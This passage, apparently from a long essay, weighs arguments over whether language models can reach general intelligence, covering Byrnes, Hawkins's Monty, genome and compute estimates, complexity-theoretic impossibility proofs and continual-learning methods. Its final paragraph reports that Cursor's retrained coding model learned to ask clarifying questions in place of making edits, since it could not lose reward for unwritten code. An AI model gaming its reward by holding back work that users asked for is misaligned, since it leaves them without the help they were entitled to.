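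Developers now add a great deal of RL to their models, so in July 2026 Byrnes wrote *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. He measures what each stage of training contributes by how much it raises the chance of completing a task, counting every doubling as one bit. In his made-up example, imitation raises the chance to 0.1% and RL then raises it to 90%. If an untrained network would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, the contributions are

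imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

RL: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits.

Byrnes bases the 0.1% on a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which found that if a model could solve a problem after RL, it could generally solve it before RL too, given perhaps a thousand attempts. He also cites an interpretability paper, co-written by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which found that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, such as going back to check an assumption. Both papers used open models that are now old, and Byrnes warns against relying on the findings too much.

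Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, by contrast, reported that longer RL training let models solve problems that the original models never solved, however many attempts they were given. Byrnes doubts that this shows a new kind of ability. On a problem with 20 steps, a model that gets each one right 10% of the time will in practice never succeed. If RL raises that figure to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time without having learned any step it couldn't do before.

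The reasoning that models write out before answering also suggests to him that RL hasn't changed them very deeply. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so nothing in RL keeps the reasoning readable, yet most of it still looks like something a person might write. A reader replied that mathematicians also write up strange new insights in ordinary words, so we can't infer much from readable notes about the thinking behind them.

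The argument is weakest where it counts bits, because a bit can be trivial or important. One reader pointed out that pretraining teaches a model which pastry a particular Norwegian bakery is known for, while RL may change how it reasons in general, which could take very little information. Byrnes largely agreed. His own account of the brain strengthens the objection, since he thinks the key to human intelligence fits into a small part of the genome. Because a small addition could still matter, he has to show that RL adds the wrong kind of thing, and the studies he cites support that only for older models.

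If Byrnes is right, language models should do best on tasks that have both human examples to copy and answers a program can check, such as debugging software. He leaves open whether checkable answers alone could take a model far beyond anything people have thought about. AlphaZero did this in chess and Go, but as of July 2026 he had not seen a language model do it.

### One brain design and many jobs

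To illustrate what he thinks is missing, Byrnes wrote in 2025 that no AI could come close to writing a business plan, founding the company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People have done this with the same type of brain that others use to design furniture or fly aircraft. People who practise operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot also get much better within a few hours, without needing a different type of brain.

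Readers objected that hardly anyone can build a billion-dollar company, so most people would fail the test. Byrnes answered that he meant it as an example of something AI obviously couldn't do yet, not as a definition of AGI. Later in the discussion he gave a better example, how an AI might learn to run a restaurant. He thinks people who expect language models to reach AGI would collect a huge set of emails and files from successful restaurant owners and train a model on them, or build a simulated restaurant for RL. Human owners instead start with what they know, make mistakes and ask for advice. For some jobs the training data would be slow or expensive to collect, and for others it doesn't exist.

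Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that the difference mattered much, because AI systems that can create their own training data quickly and cheaply would still end up able to run the restaurant. He added that people might benefit from preparing training data for hard tasks too, especially if one person could learn a skill and then copy it to everyone else. He expected that an AGI wouldn't need to prepare training data for something as easy as running a restaurant.

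This narrows the disagreement to how often somebody can produce good training data for a new job. Such data is easy to produce for programming, where a computer can generate thousands of tasks and check the results overnight. A restaurant owner may need months to find out whether a new menu was a mistake, and the lesson may not apply to the restaurant next door. Byrnes's argument is strongest for work like running a restaurant.

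### Three objections to his account

Transformers may already do what the cortex does. One reader quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who said that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader noted that several rival designs, including RWKV and Mamba, perform about as well as transformers. This could mean that the exact algorithm matters little and that most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that all these designs might share the same limitation, and that any good learner will pick up some of the same patterns because the patterns are real.

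By the age of 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while leading language models train on trillions. This comparison leaves out everything the child sees and touches, as well as what evolution provided, but the gap still makes it hard to believe that a transformer with ordinary pretraining learns in the same way as a cortex.

A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, accepted much of Byrnes's picture but disagreed about what language models lack. This reader thought that the cortex builds a huge predictive model, much as a transformer does, and that language models lack the structures underneath it. AGI might then be a language model with some extra parts attached. When another reader raised a similar possibility, Byrnes replied that the other parts were either irrelevant to language models or already familiar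 to their developers, who know about temporal-difference learning and the other general methods the brain uses.

That answer works better for the learning methods than for the rewards. Developers know how to train a network with a reward, but nobody knows exactly how the brain turns a friend's approval or an interesting puzzle into a reward. Byrnes has called for a new field on designing reward functions. So he hasn't ruled out that better rewards would add a lot to a language model, but someone would have to invent them first.

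The third objection is that the algorithm may be too complicated for anyone to find all at once. Byrnes expects a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take very little further research. A reader suggested that the core might instead consist of 20 or so separate innovations. Because evolution works by small improvements, each innovation should have been useful when it appeared, so researchers who found only a few would have a weaker system to improve. Greenblatt argued similarly that someone could explain the core of language models in a 30-page guide, but researchers still took many years to get to the current models.

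Byrnes replied that nobody needs to copy the whole brain, because some of its complexity controls things like which muscles contract when a person vomits. He also said that a partly finished brain-like algorithm might work to some extent but do everything worse than language models, in which case people would notice it only when it was nearly complete. This reasonably explains why progress might look sudden from outside, but it doesn't show that the last few pieces would be easy to find. The genome's small size doesn't show that either, because even a few megabytes of instructions can contain many separate inventions.

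### What secrecy costs his case

Byrnes also believes that people can work things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He gives no argument for this, which fits his policy of keeping such ideas private. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he adds that if the ideas are wrong, nobody loses much by not hearing them.

Greenblatt accepted that Byrnes might have good reasons for withholding his arguments, but didn't find the published ones compelling. Another reader complained that the most controversial claims in the post rested only on Byrnes's intuition. Byrnes also admits that he finds it hard to turn the supposed limit into concrete predictions about future language models. So a reader can agree with him that brains and language models learn differently without knowing which jobs the models will never manage.

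### Hawkins and the thousand brains

Byrnes asks researchers not to publish algorithms that could lead to AGI. The Thousand Brains Project, which began inside Hawkins's company Numenta, puts its code on GitHub for anyone to use.

Hawkins built on the work of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in the 1970s that the cortex consists of many copies of the same basic circuit, the cortical column. Hawkins estimates that each person has about 150,000 columns, each containing several hundred of the smaller units that Byrnes counts. He thinks that a single column can learn models of whole objects, even in the early visual areas of the cortex. In the usual textbook account, those areas detect edges and later ones combine them into objects. The columns are the "thousand brains" of Hawkins's theory.

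A column does this through movement. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) points out that columns throughout the cortex, including those in areas usually considered sensory, send signals to brain regions that control movement. The column stores what it senses in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. In a mug's reference frame, the handle stays on the same side however someone turns the mug.

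Suppose you reach into a bag and touch something smooth and curved with one finger. It could be a mug, a bowl or a bottle. You move the finger up 6 centimetres and feel a wide rim, which rules out the bottle. You then follow the side round and find a handle, so it must be the mug. The column must track how far the finger moved as well as what it felt, because a rim and a handle in the wrong places would belong to a different object.

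With three fingers you may not have to move at all:

| Finger | What it feels | What it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | A smooth curve | Mug, bowl or bottle |
| Index finger | A wide rim | Mug or bowl |
| Middle finger | A handle | Mug or frying pan |

The columns for the three fingers exchange their lists, and only the mug is on every list. Hawkins calls this voting. The columns must also agree on where the object is and which way it faces, or they might combine the handle of one thing with the rim of another.

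Hawkins believes that people also think about mathematics or politics by moving through reference frames, with ideas in place of physical features. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues found some evidence for a simpler version of this. When people imagined drawings of birds whose necks and legs changed length, their brains produced signals like those that track position in a room. But two lengths make a very simple space, and nobody has shown how a column would use a reference frame to prove a theorem.

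Hawkins's objection to language models follows from the theory. They learn from other people's writing and cannot move around an object to see its other side. This is close to LeCun's complaint. Hawkins disagrees with Byrnes about motivation. He thinks engineers can copy the cortex and leave out the older drives, whereas Byrnes thinks a brain-like system needs rewards to become capable.

### What Monty can do

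The project named its first working system Monty, after Mountcastle. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes how copies of one component, the learning module, serve as the columns. The modules exchange information in the same format, so a module connected to a camera can vote with one connected to a touch sensor.

Each module stores an object as a set of points in space, with features such as colour and curvature. When Monty senses an object, the module tracks many hypotheses about what it is, where the sensor is on it and which way it faces. After every movement, the module adds evidence to the hypotheses that predicted what the sensor found and subtracts it from the others. It can also choose a movement that will help it decide. If the leading candidates are a mug and a can, it can look where the mug would have a handle.

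The researchers tested Monty in a simulation with 77 household objects from a standard collection of 3D scans. It learned each object from 14 orientations, without earlier training on other images, and then had to identify the object and its orientation. Monty recognised most of the objects, including from unfamiliar angles and with sensor noise, and voting between modules reduced the number of movements it needed. When it learned the objects one after another, it remembered the earlier ones better than a vision transformer did, and its training took far less computation.

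These results show that a system can learn shapes quickly and keep learning without retraining a whole network, which several critics say language models can't do. But Monty had an easier task because its sensor measured depth and it had exact data on the sensor's movements, so it didn't have to work out shapes from flat pictures. Keeping a separate model for each object also makes forgetting much easier to avoid, because learning a new object just adds another model. Continual learning becomes difficult when new knowledge has to change what the system has already learned, and recognising household objects hardly tests that.

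The test objects were also rigid and were presented to Monty one at a time. The test didn't require it to understand a sentence or plan a day's work. The project calls Monty a simple first version and expects later ones to become more intelligent while keeping the same principles. So far Monty has shown that the principles work for recognising objects, a task that engineers can also do in other ways, but not that more modules would lead to general intelligence.

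### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from a broader theory of the brain, which he calls active inference. In this theory, an agent has a model of how its observations arise, and it keeps them from being too surprising by correcting the model or by acting to bring about what it expects and prefers. A cold person, for example, might put on a coat. The agent also values actions that reduce its uncertainty, such as looking round a corner, so it has a reason to explore without a separate reward for curiosity. In 2025 Conor Heins and colleagues tested a system of this kind, AXIOM, for the company VERSES, where Friston was chief scientist. AXIOM learned ten simple video games with 10,000 steps of play in each. It generally matched or beat DreamerV3, a leading system that learns from rewards using a world model, with fewer than 2 million parameters to DreamerV3's 420 million.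 However, Heins's team designed the games, which used plain coloured shapes, and built into AXIOM the assumption that the world consists of separate objects that only occasionally affect each other. That assumption suits such games well, but AXIOM would need a much richer one to handle a real setting such as a kitchen.

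## Why expect general intelligence if language models fall short

Byrnes and Hawkins start from the brain because they want to copy it. LeCun, Sutton and Marcus have other plans, but they too point to babies, squirrels or adults as evidence that a better kind of machine is possible. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Human brains are generally intelligent.
2. Brains work by physical processes, and a computer can reproduce the ones that matter for intelligence.
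3. The computation is affordable.
4. People have strong reasons to keep trying.
5. So somebody will build AGI, unless something stops the work.

In a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes says he thinks it is obvious that computer chips will eventually run brain-like algorithms that are as insightful as any human and think a hundred times faster.

This argument doesn't depend on language models, so it would be just as strong if they stopped improving. But it is incomplete without the assumption that people can find the right design, because a computer might be able to run a program that nobody ever manages to write. The most serious objections are to that assumption.

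### An expectation older than the method

Alan Turing gave much of this argument in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He predicted that in about fifty years computers would imitate people in typed conversation well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. He hoped a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He compared the machine's initial design to what a child inherits, and hoped an experimenter could find a good design faster than evolution had.

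In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. A few years later Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel as a book title. In 2011, six years before the transformer, Legg gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, provided that no global catastrophe halted progress. He based this estimate mainly on the growth of computing power and data.

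People had reasons to expect AGI long before ChatGPT, though not necessarily good ones. Simon was badly wrong about the timing, and no machine passed Turing's test by 2000. Anyone who came to expect AGI sooner because language models impressed them should return to their earlier forecast if they decide the models are a dead end. For many researchers, that earlier forecast was already that AGI would come.

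### Can a computer do what a brain does?

Few people deny that brains work by physical processes, but some doubt that a computer could reproduce the relevant ones. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, names the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose among the notable opponents.

Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, even when its answers are as good as a native speaker's. If AGI means a machine that can learn and do what people can, it could still arrive even if Searle is right about understanding.

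Penrose's objection would be more serious if it were correct. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their thinking can't consist of following such rules, and he suspects that the brain uses undiscovered physics. The usual reply is that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and people have no guarantee that the rules in their own heads are consistent. Even if Penrose is right, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same physics, although it would not be a computer in the present sense.

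Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the mind is a complex system, like the weather, and that no mathematical model can predict such systems accurately enough to emulate them. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a particular person's mind, but AGI doesn't require such a copy. A weather model can produce a realistic day of rain in Paris, even though nobody can forecast the rain there three months ahead. Likewise, a machine would need to think as well as people do, but it wouldn't need to have the same thoughts as any particular person.

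### The 775-megabyte design

At two bits for each of its 3.1 billion letters, or base pairs, the human genome comes to

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

This is about as much data as an hour of ordinary video. It is an upper limit on the design a person inherits through DNA, and the part that matters for intelligence must be smaller. By one estimate, natural selection has preserved only about 8% of the genome, or some 64 megabytes, and the rest may do little.

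The size of a full wiring diagram strengthens Byrnes's point that the genome can't specify each connection. Naming one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing the target of each of 100 trillion connections would take about 450 terabytes, almost 600,000 times the size of the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at a factor of a million or more. Genes can therefore supply only general rules for wiring a brain.

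Small experiments suggest that a compressed design can still work. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small network generated the weights of a larger one, much as genes give rise to a brain. The larger network did about as well as one trained directly. However, the tasks were very simple, such as judging whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s.

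The genome's small size, 775 megabytes, doesn't make the design easy to find. There are 2 to the power of 6.2 billion possible files of that size, and evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to get from the earliest nervous systems to people. The genome produces a brain that learns far more than the genome contains, but the program that trains a language model is also tiny compared with the weights it produces. The genome's size therefore doesn't show that researchers should copy the brain rather than improve language models.

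Some biologists think the figure is misleading for another reason. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) points out that genes specify a process of development rather than the brain itself, and that this process uses many things the genome doesn't describe. The genome can leave out anything that will reliably be there as the animal grows, which *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) calls "developmental compression".

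A kitten that spends its first few months with one eye covered remains nearly blind in that eye, even though the eye is healthy, because its genes can't finish wiring its vision without light. People need much more, including parents who talk to them and a culture that already has writing and numbers. A newborn also inherits a working cell, without which DNA does nothing. So the example we have of general intelligence is a person with a body and an upbringing, and the genome's 775 megabytes are only part of what produces that person.

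This is a strong objection to the number but a weaker one to the expectation of AGI. An engineer needs to reproduce only what the finished brain does, not the chemistry by which cells turn genes into a brain. Machines also have access to light, conversation and books. The objection does show that a good learning algorithm might still need long and expensive training before it can do much.

General intelligence may also need a body. In an essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao argued that a language model trained on the internet won't become a powerful agent, but an AI with a robot body could. Rao treated this as a reason not to worry about AI. Byrnes answered that if bodies turn out to be necessary, people will build AIs with them. He finds it hard to imagine that an AI would need a literal body to be dangerous, though he allows that a virtual one might help during training.

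### How much computing a brain does

People think with limited computational resources, a claim cognitive scientists call the tractable cognition thesis. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that the limit holds whether the brain works alone or with help from the body and surroundings. A theory on which thinking took millions of years would be wrong about people. Running a mind therefore takes a finite amount of computational resources, and researchers have tried to estimate that amount.

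One way to estimate the computing needed to match the brain is to count the signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each receives about 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second in total. Joseph Carlsmith used this method among others in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and concluded that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier estimated the computing needed to do the retina's work and multiplied it by the relative size of the brain.

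Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, can perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision.

| Estimate | Operations a second | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998), scaling up from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 0.05 |
| Carlsmith (2020), more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 0.5 |
| High end of the signal count | 10¹⁷ | 45 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), simulating neurons that fire | 10¹⁸ | 450 |
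| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), simulating the electrical behaviour of each cell in detail | 10²² | 4.5 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100 million, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how much detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what it would take to emulate an actual brain, which is harder than matching its abilities. Neurons are noisy, so thinking probably can't depend on the exact state of every cell. A large company could afford the hardware for every row but the last, and the hardware for the first two costs less than a car. Byrnes, whose estimate is near the low end, thinks a brain's calculations take fewer operations per second than one good graphics chip provides.

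Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. If a computer had to store one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, it would need 100 terabytes, more than the memory of 500 B200 chips. Byrnes guesses that the brain's capacity is no more than that of a single chip, but he is confident only that it is less than that of 1,000 chips.

These numbers make it hard to argue that AGI is impossible because computers are too slow, but they are much weaker evidence that AGI is close. The fastest supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate in 2005, and two decades later researchers still disagree about what program would produce AGI. Either his estimate was too low or computing power was never the only thing missing. The table also leaves out the computing needed to train the system and to test designs that fail.

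### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a machine could think in principle. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and deny that anyone can build a thinking machine in practice.

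Their argument is a theorem about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to make a program that behaves like a person by learning from examples of what people do. They give her every advantage they can think of:

- A program that behaves like people exists, and it may be one that runs quickly.
- Her examples are perfect. Each pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, without errors or bias.
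- She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
- She doesn't have to succeed every time, and her program only has to beat random guessing by a little.

In symbols, her program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) is something a person might do in s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of humanlike ones in that situation. The fraction is therefore the success rate of guessing. The last term is the margin by which she must beat guessing, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin can be very small. For situations of 1,000 bits, 1/n would be 0.1 percentage points.

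Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it for long situations without an astronomical amount of time or data. They link it to a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, you are given examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and told that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could give it the examples, and if it produced a program that did better than chance, you would know that a perfect program existed. A fast method for her problem would therefore give a fast method for the other one, which is impossible on standard assumptions in the theory of computation.

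They conclude that today's systems are "decoys" that look human in casual use, and that careful tests will always expose the difference, however much the systems are scaled up.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a mismatch between the informal argument that machine learning can't produce AGI and the formal proof. The informal argument is about learning from examples of human behaviour, but the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample from quickly. No method can learn from some of those sources, such as one where the right answer is the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. The theorem shows that no method can learn from every possible source, which computer scientists have known for decades, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is impossible to learn from.

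Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

Language models raise a similar difficulty. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random guess at the next token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. Models that learned from human writing do far better than that, even in long documents. Van Rooij and colleagues expect good results to disappear under strict testing, but their theorem sets such a low standard that a system could fail many strict tests and still meet it.

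Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour may be unlearnable, since people can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, such as encrypting a message. Guerzhoy replies that the intermediate steps on the paper would make the procedure much easier to learn. If the examples leave out the steps and the secret key, nobody can predict the result, but we learn little about intelligence from that. He also notes that a learner may happen to suit its subject, as one design of neural network suits photographs, and a repaired proof would have to rule out a learner that suits people. He doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is achievable, and human behaviour may still be too hard to learn for some reason nobody has found.

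Even a repaired theorem would count against some routes to general intelligence more than others. Dr. Ingenia learns by imitating people, which is how pretraining works and what Sutton and Byrnes think is the wrong approach. Sutton's agent would learn from the results of its own actions. It would have to be good at things, but it wouldn't have to behave like a person, just as a chess engine can play well while making moves that no grandmaster would consider.

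Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that calling AGI "inevitable" is a very strong claim, and I think this point holds even without the theorem. To be sure of finding something, you need a method that is certain to find it in a realistic time, and nobody has one for AGI.

The people who built the first aeroplanes had no such method either, and it was still reasonable to expect them to succeed. But an existence proof can lead people to expect success too soon. The sun shows that nuclear fusion releases energy, and governments have had strong reasons to copy it since the 1950s, but no fusion plant yet supplies a city with electricity.

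### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

Other critics object to the goal itself. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) goes further and argues that claims about AGI have no definite meaning until someone states which tasks they cover, how often each task comes up, what counts as success and how much time and computing the machine may use.

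He finds problems with the usual short definitions. "Human-level" fails because people differ enormously, and no one has specified which person or tasks to use for comparison. "Able to solve any problem" fails because mathematicians have proved that there are problems no program can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with theorems showing that no learner beats the others on average across all possible tasks.

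Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. Suppose the standard is success on 95% of tasks, and a system achieves 95.5%. If 1% of the tasks, all ones it can do, are replaced with tasks it can't, its score drops to 94.5% and it no longer qualifies. But the system is almost as useful as before, so the change in status is mostly a result of using a pass mark. Slight changes to every task, such as new wording, are more worrying because a brittle system might then fail at a large share of them.

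None of this is an argument against building the machines that researchers in the earlier sections want. People can't solve every problem or learn every possible pattern either, and Majumdar says he isn't disputing the practical value of broad competence. Someone who dislikes the word could ask whether a machine will be able to learn any job that people are now paid to do, at a similar cost. That question has an answer, even if it is somewhat vague. His criticism matters for forecasts because two people who both predict "AGI by 2040" may mean quite different things.

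### Possible, eventual, and worth planning for

People often slide between three conclusions that need different support:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AGI is possible in principle | Brains are generally intelligent, and a machine can reproduce what matters about them |
| Somebody will build it eventually | All of that, plus affordable computing, a design that people can find, lasting reasons to try, and nothing that stops the work for good |
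| It is worth planning for now | A real chance that it arrives within the period the planner cares about, and something useful to do beforehand |

The case that AGI is possible is very strong. Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith deny that computers could achieve it, but van Rooij and colleagues don't, even though they are among the firmest opponents of the idea that AGI is coming.

Eventual success is less certain, mainly because researchers still have to find a design that works. The incentive to look for one looks likely to last, since wages make up roughly half of the world's income and a machine that could do most jobs would be worth a large part of that. Unlike evolution, researchers can also examine working brains, keep good ideas from failed projects and test a design in days. These are good reasons to expect somebody to succeed eventually, but they don't show when, and a war, a lasting ban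 or a lack of money could stop the work first.

People can plan for AGI without being certain that it will ever be built, just as a town may build a wall against a flood that has only a 10% chance of coming in the next thirty years. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in the year 2500 may also see no reason to do anything about it today. Byrnes thinks that preparation should start now even if AGI is many decades away, because he expects the preparation to take a long time.

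## Whether language models can be extended instead of replaced

The case for eventual AGI doesn't favour any particular design, so the one that works could still be a language model with added parts. Continual learning is a good test of this idea. Sutton and Byrnes see its absence as a sign that language models are the wrong kind of machine, while many developers see continual learning as the next feature to build. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, concedes that today's models "remain largely static" after release and proposes a remedy.

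### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a system can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. His example is a deep Q network, a type of program introduced by DeepMind in 2013 that learns Atari games by trial and error. It starts playing Breakout with random moves and gets better over a million rounds of training. Someone then trains a transformer to predict the network's moves throughout this training, freezes the transformer's weights, and has it continue the game by repeatedly choosing the move it predicts the network would most likely make next.

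The real network would keep improving over the next 10 million moves and might discover tricks it had never used, but Byrnes thinks the transformer wouldn't. The network improves because a training program keeps changing its weights. The transformer's weights are fixed, so it would have to work out what those changes would have done using only its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing an input.

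If the network updates its weights once every four moves, it makes 2.5 million updates, each starting from the result of the one before. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps 100 of them. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that a single pass can carry out only about as many successive learning steps as there are layers, however long the input is. If each step took one layer, the transformer could reproduce 100 of the 2.5 million updates in one pass, or 0.004%.

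Byrnes accepts that imitation would work with unlimited computing power. A method that could search through every possible program would find the network's learning program and run it. But training a transformer can only produce the transformer that best imitates the network. He concludes that, in practice, the only way to find out what a learner will know after millions of updates is to carry out the updates.

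Byrnes argues that a reasoning model can't overcome the limit on its layers by reading back what it has written. In his thought experiment, developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a language model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Each time the model produces a token, its first layers start afresh from the words in its input, and the remaining layers have to build up the whole chain of ideas. In Byrnes's view, the model's own notes only add more text to process in the same way. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so by the tenth week she can understand a page that she couldn't in the first.

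A reader replied that good notes could explain a new idea in words the model has already learned, so that its early layers could process it quickly. RL could reward the model for writing explanations that work for it. The reader agreed that current models are bad at writing such explanations and that RL would be an inefficient way to teach them. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

In one smaller test, in 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers on records of RL agents learning, and reported that the transformers then improved at new tasks while their weights stayed fixed. Byrnes suspects that the new tasks were too similar to the old ones. He suggests cutting off the records before the RL agent reaches its best performance and checking whether the transformer goes on to beat it. One reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a rule for choosing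 between slot machines, using records of 50 steps, and found that the network kept learning until step 100. But that rule only requires a count and an average for each machine, while a deep Q network has to change a very large number of weights.

Another reader worried that ten years ago the same argument would have ruled out a network that could do eight hours of a programmer's work, since the programmer has to learn an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that a person who had read 2 billion lines of code could do that work without learning anything new. He may be right, but anyone could say this about any task a model completes. The linear algebra experiment is a better test because the experimenters would control what the model already knew.

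Byrnes says the argument doesn't show that language models are stupid, or that they can't lead to superintelligence. It also doesn't cover a system whose code keeps updating the weights after release. He would count that as real continual learning if it worked, but would credit the updating code, not imitation. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, though when a reader challenged him on this, he answered that time will tell.

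### Long contexts and written notes

The simplest way to extend a model without changing its weights is to have it write notes after each task. The harness, the software that runs the model, then puts the relevant notes into later inputs. One of Byrnes's critics suggested training models to do this well. The model would do one task, write notes, and use them on a second task, with a reward that depended on both tasks.

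In 2025 Qizheng Zhang and colleagues tested a harness called ACE, which keeps a growing list of tips and edits them one at a time. It beat other methods by an average of 10.6% on tasks in simulated phone apps and 8.6% on financial analysis. In one of their runs, a simpler method that rewrote all its notes each time had 18,282 tokens of notes and got 66.7% of tasks right. The next rewrite shrank the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it got without any notes.

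It is hard to tell whether a model has learned from its notes or was already good at the task. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) addresses this by hiding a pattern in each of six fields, including demand forecasting and database queries. A model can't know the pattern from pretraining, so it improves only if it uses earlier attempts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) put eleven variants of leading models through a fixed series of workplace tasks, with the weights frozen but the harnesses able to keep saved information. The paper concluded that continual learning was still a key challenge for current harnesses. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same kind of test to machine-learning research, measuring whether what an agent keeps from one project changes how it starts and explores the next.

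Byrnes thinks better note-taking won't solve the underlying problem. He imagines giving an adult from 30,000 BC a database of useful facts from 1,000 textbooks and asking for a cheaper laser sensor. Almost every entry would use words that would take the person years to understand. The comparison is unfair to language models in one way, because their training already covers, at least in part, nearly everything people have written down. Notes should therefore work well for a company's coding rules or a client's preferences, which combine familiar ideas in a new way, but they are much less promising for a new science.

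### Fine-tuning on what the model has done

Regular fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, could move what a model has learned out of its notes and into its weights. In SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT, a model reads a passage and writes its own study material, such as a list of the passage's implications. After fine-tuning on this material, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write material that leads to better answers. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 47.0% after training on material it had learned to write. Material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, led to a slightly lower score. But the model's performance on earlier passages declined as it learned new ones.

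Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, trains a language model on news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about events, which a second language model writes. To ensure the models hadn't already seen the answers, the researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup won by Brazil. Inc. Russia reports that Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 63.32% for one of the best earlier methods. For Gemma 3, the figures were 79.07% and 53.73%. The gains were largest on questions that required linking several events. The updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and an ordinary database search worked better for those.

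Some companies already fine-tune on real use. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has retrained its model on users' sessions as often as every five hours. This partly answers Sutton's complaint that a model in use gets no reward, because the users' reactions provide one. But these rewards can also teach the wrong behavior. At one point Cursor's model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Every user also gets the same updated model, so it doesn't learn one particular job as a new employee would.

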